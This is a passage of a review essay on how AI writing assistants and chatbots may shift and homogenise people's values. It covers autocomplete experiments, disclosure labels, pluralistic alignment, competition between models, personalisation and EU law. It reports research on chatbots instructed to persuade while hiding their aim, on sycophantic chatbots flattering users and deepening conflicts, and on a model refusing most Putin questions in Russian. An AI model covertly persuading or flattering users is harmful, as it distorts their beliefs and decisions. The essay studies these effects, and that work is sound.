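If using the models makes people's ideas more alike, the diversity of their messages should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also expected diversity to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer data replaced an old one. The trend turned downwards on their main measure at all three replacements for which they had data, but the result for the last GPT-3.5 replacement was unclear on other measures.

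They then followed the 1% most active users to check whether the change came only from different people joining. All six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant, and the change in their main measure was not.

The timing of the drops suggests that the updates may have played a part, because most other influences on what people write would not change on the same day. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data. If it were better at programming or refused different requests, people might use it for different things. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage.

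The measure also tracks what people discuss, not their opinions about it. If every user began asking about abortion, measured diversity would fall even if half supported it and half opposed it. Users could also come to agree about every subject while still discussing as many as before.

A loss of variety would amount to value lock-in only if the remaining values also became very hard to revise. In the mathematical model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people can return to their starting opinions once the AI system is gone, but in the one by Qiu and colleagues they can't, because they have become too sure of their new ones. Researchers therefore need to measure how confident people are as well as what they believe. Li and colleagues found that people keep an AI adviser's level of confidence when they later decide alone, which makes the outcome in Qiu and colleagues' model harder to dismiss.

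### A system that kept opponents talking

AI systems can also counteract this loss of variety. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, suggested messages that took account of everyone's views led people to spend more time in groups with those who disagreed with them.

The researchers ran 80 sessions of 6 to 15 people and chose for each the political topic that most divided the participants. Participants discussed it in groups of three or four for three minutes, and could then stay, join another group or start a new one. They did this four times. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages to participants. It was instructed either to reinforce the participant's stance "even if it is divisive" or to acknowledge the others' points and find common ground.

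Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. It is 1 when people talk only to those who share their stance and around 0 when opinions don't affect who talks to whom. With the cooperative suggestions, the correlation fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds. Compared with sessions without AI, the change was −0.056 a round (95% interval −0.095 to −0.017). With the suggestions that reinforced people's own stance, the change compared with sessions without AI was −0.010 a round (−0.049 to 0.029), which is consistent with no effect. But in those sessions, the average opinions of different groups moved apart faster than they did without AI.

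These effects appeared even though about a quarter of the people who received cooperative suggestions never sent one. But heavy users sent more messages than others, and 96% of adopted suggestions went out unchanged. Heavy users were not detectably more likely than light users to end up in mixed company. As with slanted edits, other people's AI systems affected non-users, though here the effect may have been welcome.

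The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that AI-written messages must drive people into like-minded groups, but weaker evidence against the worry about a shared slant. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point. In the simplest version of the network model, the pattern of connections doesn't affect how far the average opinion moves, because the factor contains only λ and m. A society could therefore become less segregated while a slanted system moved its average opinion as much as before.

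The cooperative suggestions also favour some values. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may privilege particular norms of civility, and that mixing is not always good, for example when it exposes people to harassment. Someone who thinks an injustice calls for anger could reasonably object to software that makes every reply more agreeable.

The result also has limits. The participants were strangers who talked for twelve minutes and could leave a group with one click, unlike colleagues or relatives. The explanation that a more positive tone kept the groups mixed relies on correlations. The researchers tested written instructions without AI suggestions in May 2026, at least nine months after the main experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive instructions or suggestions.

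### What a long-run study would need

None of this research follows people's values for long enough to show whether small shifts add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run randomised experiments. Outside researchers could run such experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

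To test whether small shifts add up across a society, researchers would have to randomise access to a writing tool by community rather than by individual. If the tool affects non-users through what they read, a comparison of individual users and non-users will show little difference because both groups will move together. The communities should have little contact with each other, as separate towns or language groups might, and researchers would need to survey both users and non-users in each one. They would have to run these surveys outside the platform, because the tool may change what people write without changing what they think.

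The study would also have to continue after the tool was removed. If researchers withdrew it from half the communities after a year and kept surveying them, they could measure how quickly the shift faded and whether some of it lasted, which the totals in the table depend on.

The number of people a study needs depends on which total is right. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a study would need about 22 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 21-point difference. Detecting a 0.8-point difference would take about 15,000 in each, and more if the researchers randomised communities, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. A drift as large as Reiser imagines would therefore be hard to miss if anyone compared the right groups, but a small one could go unnoticed for years.

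Testing the training loop would be harder, because it needs the developer's cooperation. The developer would have to train two versions of a model that differed only in whether they had learnt from recent users, give each to a different set of communities, and repeat this over several generations of models. That would separate the effect of the loop from the other changes in each update.

Researchers could start with a cheaper test. LinkedIn has withdrawn its post-improving feature, so they can check whether former users' posts on contested topics have become more cautious again, and whether posts by people who never used the feature have changed in the same way.

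## Do disclosure and a choice of systems reduce the influence?

Governments and companies can disclose a model's slant or offer people a choice of systems without waiting for long-run studies. Disclosure is cheaper, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on what a neutral answer would be. But it protects people only if they can resist a slant once they know about it. Researchers have tested whether people can do so, using writing tools that suggest how to finish a sentence.

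### Warnings about biased suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

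People who saw suggestions were about twice as likely to argue the model's side as people who wrote alone, even though they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable version said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical version had a similar effect in the opposite direction (d = 0.19). Haste explains only part of the change in what people wrote, because people who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that leaned towards the model's side. Few users noticed the slant. Only 30% of those who disagreed with the model said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those who agreed with it.

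Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total to test whether warnings reduce the influence of biased AI suggestions. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote an essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote alone. GPT-3.5 gave another group suggestions of about 24 words, always in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before they started writing.

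The researchers then surveyed everyone, mixing in questions on other topics to hide what the study was about. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who had written alone.

The fixed list shifted people's views less than the autocomplete did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that part of the influence comes from people putting the model's views into their own essays. The comparison is imperfect because the list came before the writing and the suggestions came during it. Declining the suggestions didn't fully protect people from the influence. About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, and they still moved towards the model's position. They may have put its arguments in their own words, or spent longer thinking about one side.

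The other experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 leaned conservative on some and liberal on others. People who wrote with the model moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote alone didn't move.

Researchers told some participants before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, says Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

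It isn't clear why the warnings failed. People may work out what they think partly from what they have just written. If so, a warning about the tool would do little, because the essay still looks like the writer's own work. People may also have adjusted their stated views to match their essays, or found the model's arguments easier to recall. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. They also could not show how long the shift lasts, or how much people's views would shift with an ordinary writing tool that had no instructions to take a side.

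People often accept what a tool does to their writing even when they can see it. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and asked 11,091 readers what they thought of the writers. The writers seemed more opinionated, more positive and more competent when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, users were less willing to accept the results. A company that corrected its writing tool might therefore lose some users to a competitor that didn't.

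### What a label has to reveal

Many proposed rules would require only a label saying that a message comes from an AI system. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

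The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the effect. Few people had firm views on the policies, which should have made any difference between the labels easier to detect.

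Other studies do report a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match the messages' effect on their opinions. This may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

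Disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence if it includes the chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including which policy it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it must hide its aim.

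The plain label probably failed because people already knew that they were talking with a chatbot. At least 98% in every group knew this, even without a label. Those who had read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave early, so the smaller effect didn't come from shorter conversations.

The disclosure halved the influence but did not eliminate it, even under favourable conditions. People read the instructions just before the chat, and many may stop reading such a notice after seeing it a hundred times. All the disclosures were also true, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a campaign lies about its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit for this reason.

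People's political loyalties also affect how they respond to a warning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports on 2,144 Americans who each talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that the model's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. In a stronger version of the warning, Republicans also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw one of him with Donald Trump.

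In the study, people who thought ChatGPT was biased were harder to persuade. But Republicans and Democrats had read opposite warnings about the same model, so a warning can make people resist a model even if it misdescribes the model's slant. Here, the warnings made people resist the view that most economists hold. A disclosure that lowers trust in everything a chatbot says could leave people less influenced but worse informed.

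Flattery may be harder to resist than argument. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends.

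The title slightly overstates the results. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a benefit as negligible only if they could rule out one as large as d = 0.15. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extended to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, so by that standard the warnings might still have helped a little.

These experiments suggest that disclosure works best when it reveals a specific aim. Such disclosure is useful against a campaign or government that instructs a chatbot to persuade people. But when a model's slant comes from its training text, there is no such aim to reveal. A company could disclose only a measurement, for example that the model's edits make posts about nuclear energy three points more favourable. People might be able to correct for a figure like that, but these experiments didn't test whether they can.

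### Disclosure for people other than the reader

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help users resist a slant. Most people will never read a system prompt, but Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's lean on abortion to its prompt because X had published it. A journalist can report such a finding, and if the company then corrects the prompt, users see explanations that are less slanted.

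Public pressure could work in a similar way. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties. The plain AI label had no such effect. A campaign that expects to have to publish its instructions may therefore choose milder ones.

Buyers can also use information that individual readers can't. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests how accurately models state the positions of 64 German parties, and which values from the German constitution their answers support or oppose. An official choosing a model for a whole ministry has far more reason to study such results than a citizen with one question about her taxes.

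Disclosure may also lead people to change systems. The explicit warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again (d = −0.11 to −0.15). If people did use it less, they would be less exposed to its flattery. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels may help people decide what to read, though their experiment did not measure this.

All these benefits depend on other people acting on the information. Disclosure changes very little if nobody tests the model, if the company ignores the results, or if every alternative has the same slant.

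### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a single model to represent several viewpoints. Suppose 60% of a country's adults want schools to ban phones all day, 30% want pupils to have them at lunch, and 10% want no rule.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer. A parent who asks about phones in schools gets the case for a ban, for lunchtime use and for no rule. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
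- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model can faithfully answer from a particular perspective. A parent who says that she values independence above all might get the case for no rule.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. About 60% of parents hear that schools should ban phones, 30% hear that lunchtime use is best, and 10% hear that schools need no rule.

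For a model M and a question x, Overton pluralism means that M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. A steerable model's answer M(x, a) must follow from the chosen perspective a. With distributional pluralism, the probability that the model gives answer y equals the share of group G that would give y.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Somebody has to decide how large that part must be. Parents would hear all three views about phones if the threshold were 5%, but they would never hear the case for no rule if it were 15%.

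A distributional model would match the country's range of views perfectly while giving each parent only one side. This makes it better suited to tasks such as testing survey questions on a simulated public than to giving advice. It also needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose views a general product like ChatGPT should match. Their early results suggest that after a model has learnt from raw text, the usual further training makes its answers less like the population's range of views.

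Overton pluralism resembles the technique that Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism. One earlier system implemented it by consulting several models that represented different communities and using another model to summarise their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives in a single answer. If this works well, even a cheap chatbot could offer a range of views.

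All three definitions cover a model's answers but not how those answers affect people. A parent who reads three views may weigh them all or just remember the first one.

### How much competing models differ

A society can rely on competition between models instead of building several viewpoints into one model. People then need models that differ, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models often don't. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from every model.

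The researchers turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of responses, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 25 models compared it to a river.

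Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that similarity scores mean little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, although they acknowledge that this is only a reference for the scale. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a paragraph about oxygen. So Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

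Some of the effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, while the original paper reports 61.2% for all pairs under one of its settings. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and neither team measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

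*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who gave standard creativity tests to models and people. The models' responses were considerably more alike than the people's, even after allowing for differences in how the responses were structured. This is some evidence for the worry about sameness, at least for creative tasks.

Better prompts can make responses more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues used several prompts to ask the same 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, including one that told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among responses that expressed an identifiable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A company could put such an instruction in its system prompt so that users wouldn't have to ask for variety.

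Similar metaphors don't necessarily mean similar values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) examines values more directly, using 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The value profiles of every pair of the ten models tested correlated at 0.99 or higher, wherever the developers were based. A profile shows which values a model favours overall, so two models with nearly identical profiles could still respond differently to particular dilemmas. The models also ranked values much as the study's 47 human participants did. Someone who switches between these models is therefore unlikely to find one with very different priorities, and may find all of their priorities familiar.

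Grok is the one exception on party politics. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal) in 20 role-played scenarios. Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok scored below zero. The paper gives two figures for Grok, −22.7 and an average of −7.81. Only the average fits its statement that Grok's lean was not statistically significant. Grok also varied much more between scenarios than most of the other models, so a user couldn't rely on it for a consistently conservative view.

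This agrees with Parikh's finding that Grok and an OpenAI model recommended opposite parties in nearly every race. The choice between companies can therefore be real, but mostly because of one company. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a two-dimensional political map, although other tests might place them differently.

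### A national model and a national classroom

A country can try to widen the choice of systems by supporting its own model. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model in September 2025 and published its training data and methods. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English. Anyone can download Apertus and build it into a product, so the Swiss government doesn't control what people do with it.

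Outsiders can investigate a slant in Apertus much more thoroughly than one in ChatGPT, since they can search the text Apertus learnt from and retrain it without some of that text. But Apertus has no influence on people who keep using ChatGPT. Swiss voters also disagree, so a national model such as Apertus may reflect the country's average views quite well and still lean against the views of many citizens.

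Adapting a foreign model costs less than training a national one from scratch, but the result may keep some of the original's values. The reward models that Christian and colleagues studied kept traces of the values of the models they started from. The same could happen when a country trains an American model further on its own examples. Apertus avoids this problem because its developers trained it from scratch, although its training text still comes largely from the same internet.

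Local development also doesn't guarantee local knowledge. On *MÖVE*'s test of German party positions, the ten most accurate models included some from every region in the comparison, and larger models generally did better. A model can hardly treat a party fairly if it gets the party's position wrong, though knowing the position isn't enough.

Neighbours who use the same AI system may also get different political information if they speak different languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A government that tests a system only in the country's main language will miss these differences.

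El Salvador has chosen a foreign company's model for its schools. In December 2025, its government and xAI, which develops Grok, announced a plan to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. By October 2026, the programme would be less than halfway through even if it were on schedule.

The plan could greatly benefit a pupil whose school has too few teachers. But it puts one developer's system in most of the country's classrooms, and a pupil can't easily pick another tutor. Grok's instructions as a tutor would differ from its instructions on X. The Salvadoran government could ask xAI to publish the tutoring instructions and to notify the government before changing them.

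Researchers could also use the tutor's gradual introduction to compare pupils with and without it, much as the study of Chinese textbooks did. The comparison would be more reliable if the government chose the early schools by lottery.

Switzerland's approach adds a model that no one has to use, while El Salvador's provides one model to nearly every pupil. A government could combine the two by approving several models and letting schools choose. If most schools chose the same one, the pupils would be no better off than under a single contract.

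### Values to suit each user

Developers can also adapt a model to each person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats this personalisation as steerable pluralism in which the model is steered towards the user's own values. Like Fisher and colleagues' reflective neutrality, this is attractive because nobody can inject values that the user already has. A devout user who asks how to divide an inheritance could get advice that takes her religion seriously, rather than advice suited to the average customer in California.

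The main objection is that a system learning to share people's values may learn to flatter them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites recent research which found that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do about the same situation. Users also trusted and preferred these chatbots. Training a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more agreeable, whatever the company's policy on values.

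Personalisation is not the same as flattery. The devout user may want advice that respects her faith, but she doesn't necessarily want to hear that her brother deserves nothing. A good adviser would use her values to show her that she is treating him unfairly. This is difficult for developers because a user in the middle of a quarrel may give that answer a low rating.

Flattery can also do harm without adding any new values. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict. They also cite a paper by Rathje and colleagues; according to its title, such chatbots increase "attitude extremity and overconfidence". If liberals and conservatives each become more certain that they are right, the average opinion may stay the same while the two sides move further apart.

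A small version of this may already exist. The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT's memory tilted its election answers very slightly towards the user's party, although users hadn't asked for that.

Too much agreement would also remove one benefit of chatbots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a 2025 finding that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they consider it less biased than a person. There is preliminary evidence that this can reduce hostility towards the other side.

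Someone also has to decide what a user's values are. If the system infers them from her age, religion and home town, it may stereotype her, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues raise for steerable models generally. If she chooses them from a menu, the company decides what the options are. She may also change her mind, and a system that relies on her old answers could make that harder. Developers could reduce these problems by letting users see and edit their profiles, and by having the system give the best opposing argument on contested questions.

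### Size, direction and concentration

A simple model helps to compare the remedies. Suppose that people's opinions on a 100-point scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Each person asks an AI system a question, gets an answer at position y, and moves a fraction k of the way towards it:

new opinion = x + k(y − x)

The average opinion then moves towards the average answer by k times the gap between them. If k is 0.1 and everyone gets an answer at 60, the average rises to 51. The standard deviation falls to 18, because everyone has moved towards the same point.

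| What people receive | Average afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One system, which answers 60 | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| The same system, with a disclosure that halves k | 50.5 | 19.0 |
| Five systems, which answer 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| Five systems, which answer 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 | 50.0 | 18.0 |
| Answers distributed like the population's opinions | 50.0 | 18.1 |
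| Answers that match each user's opinion | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Answers 20% further from the middle than each user's opinion | 50.0 | 20.4 |

Disclosure that lowers k reduces the influence but doesn't change its direction. The disclosure of intent that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested roughly halved the effect, while the warnings about autocomplete apparently left it unchanged.

Offering a choice of systems changes the direction of the influence only if it changes the systems' average answer. Five systems whose answers average 60 move the public as far as one system that always answers 60. The five also preserve hardly any more disagreement than the one, at least if people choose among them at random, because each answer still pulls its reader towards the same part of the scale. More disagreement would survive if people picked the system closest to their own view.

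Having five systems helps mainly by limiting any one company's influence. If a company with every user raises its answers by 10 points, the average opinion rises by 1 point. If it has a fifth of the users, the average rises by only 0.2. If it has four-fifths, the average still rises by 0.8, so four small competitors provide very little protection against one dominant company. A national model reduces this concentration if it draws people away from the dominant system, but increases it if the government makes it the only system in every school.

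Personalised answers can leave both the average opinion and the disagreement unchanged if they match people's views exactly. If they flatter people instead, the disagreement grows. If each answer were 20% further from the middle than the user's current opinion, the standard deviation would rise from 20 to 24.4 after ten questions. This model gives every system the same k, but users trust a flattering chatbot more, so they may also move further towards its answers. The two sides would then separate faster.

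## What the law reaches

Laws about influence mostly target people who set out to mislead others, or influence that does serious harm. The post about AI in schools involves neither. The platform's model could have made it more enthusiastic without anyone at the platform intending it, and one enthusiastic post does no obvious damage. The worry is that the same tool edits many people's posts in the same direction.

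Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this is legal in the European Union and call it a "severe accountability gap". They are partly right, but some of the rules go further than they suggest.

### Which European rules apply now

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. Its duties have begun in stages since then, and a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The transparency duties still apply from August 2, 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

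| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques | February 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure and marking of AI content | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, Annex III | High-risk uses, including systems meant to influence votes | December 2, 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Systemic risks on very large platforms | August 2023 for the first platforms |

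The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Providers of writing tools that were already on the market may also have a little longer to mark the tools' outputs. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed on a deadline of December 2, 2026.

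### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

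Tsirtsis and colleagues don't discuss this ban, although it is the AI Act's most direct rule on influence. The ban can apply without bad intent if the effect is distorting. But it almost certainly wouldn't cover the edited post, because the user could read every word of the new version, so the technique was not subliminal, and nobody designed the tool to manipulate her. A lawyer might argue that a slant nobody notices works below people's awareness, but would still have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the effect is small changes to millions of posts.

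The ban could apply if a platform secretly instructed its model to slant users' posts towards one candidate while telling users that the model preserved the posts' meaning. Someone would still have to prove the harm.

### Marks and labels

Article 50 comes closer to covering the edited post. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar, is exempt. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an edit is not standard if it materially changes a text's meaning, style or intent.

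Turning a cautious "might" into a call to embrace AI changes all three, so the platform should probably mark the post. European law already distinguishes edits that preserve meaning from edits that don't, which is close to what Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. But the mark shows only that an AI system altered the text, not what the user first wrote or which way the edit moved her opinion. Readers would also need a detection tool to find the mark, and a reason to use it.

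The exception also covers minor stylistic polishing. That makes sense for one post, but slight shifts in the same direction can add up over a million posts. Translations are exempt as well, even though a translator has to choose between words with different connotations. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exception differently.

A separate rule requires a visible label on AI-generated or manipulated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The Commission counts opinions as information for this purpose, so a post about AI in schools could qualify. Whoever uses the system must add the label, but the AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, such as a parent sharing her opinion.

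An education consultant who posts on LinkedIn to win clients may need an AI label on her posts. She can avoid the label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Accepting an edit because it sounds livelier does not count as a review. Newspapers can also lose this exemption if they have an AI system rewrite an article after the editor has approved it.

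Tsirtsis and colleagues expect that platforms will rarely have to add these labels themselves. The guidelines support this view, since a platform that only distributes other people's posts is not legally a user of the AI system. Grok's explanations on X probably don't need the visible label either, because the Commission says a news summary shown only to the person who asked a chatbot for it is not published text.

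Article 50 also requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but the Commission says this duty doesn't cover autocomplete, the kind of tool that shifted people's views in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The omission may not matter much, since plain AI labels did little to reduce persuasion in other experiments.

### Duties on the companies that build models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must test their models for a tendency to push texts in one direction. An annex partly answers this by requiring the documentation to cover methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data, "where applicable". The Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. But a company could document its checks on the training data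 without measuring how its model edits a post.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits are unlikely to count as a systemic risk, which they describe in terms of illegal, false or discriminatory content. That list comes from a recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act. The recital also names "harmful bias", which the researchers quote in a footnote. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more broadly than the recital, including foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it doesn't mention intent.

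So their reading is too narrow, although their conclusion may still be correct. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models shift posts too. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations for each of a model's parameters and each token (word or fragment of a word) of training text. For Gemma 3 12B, with 12 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives

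6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²³

This is less than a tenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, but unless it designates the one that turned 61% of anti-feminist posts into feminist ones, that model's provider has no duties under Article 55.

Companies can show that they comply with these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Every company that signs the chapter on safety must assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", for example through deception or personalised targeting, so an accidental lean towards certain values doesn't fit the description.

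The code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to democratic processes and freedom of expression. A company that knew its writing tool leaned one way would find it hard to leave this out of its assessment. But the code doesn't require companies to test for a lean, so a company may never learn that its tool has one. The Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the office would still need a reason to investigate.

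### Elections and large platforms

Annex III of the AI Act treats systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to be used for influencing elections or voting behaviour. Tsirtsis and colleagues rightly conclude that an ordinary editing tool falls outside this category. They add that the Act might apply if researchers proved that such tools affect votes. This seems doubtful for Annex III, because proof of an effect does not establish that the makers intended it. A campaign's persuasion chatbot would be a much clearer case, but the rules for these high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

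The Digital Services Act is more promising because it doesn't depend on intent. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn, must assess systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of their services. These include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. The platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

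Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased edits as a systemic risk, because the edits don't seem to violate human rights or spread falsehoods. But Article 34 lists effects on civic discourse separately from illegal content, so an edit can contribute to a risk without being illegal or false. Their stronger argument is that nobody has yet shown that these edits change public opinion on a real platform. But platforms have to assess foreseeable effects as well as proven ones, and the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues make this effect easier to foresee.

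A platform that offers an "Improve my post" button should therefore probably include it in its risk assessment. The law doesn't specify how large a lean is acceptable or how to measure one, so the platform could examine the button briefly and conclude that the risk is small. An outside auditor would review its work, and vetted researchers can request data, but enforcement is uncertain. In 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act, partly over researchers' access to data.

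Consumer law may fill part of the gap. The Commission's guidelines mention an EU directive that prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. A company that promised its editor would keep "your voice and meaning" could break this rule by accident if the editor regularly changed people's opinions. A regulator would still have to show that the promise was likely to affect a choice, such as whether to use the tool, and a company could avoid breaking the rule by promising less.

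### Rules that prescribe the values

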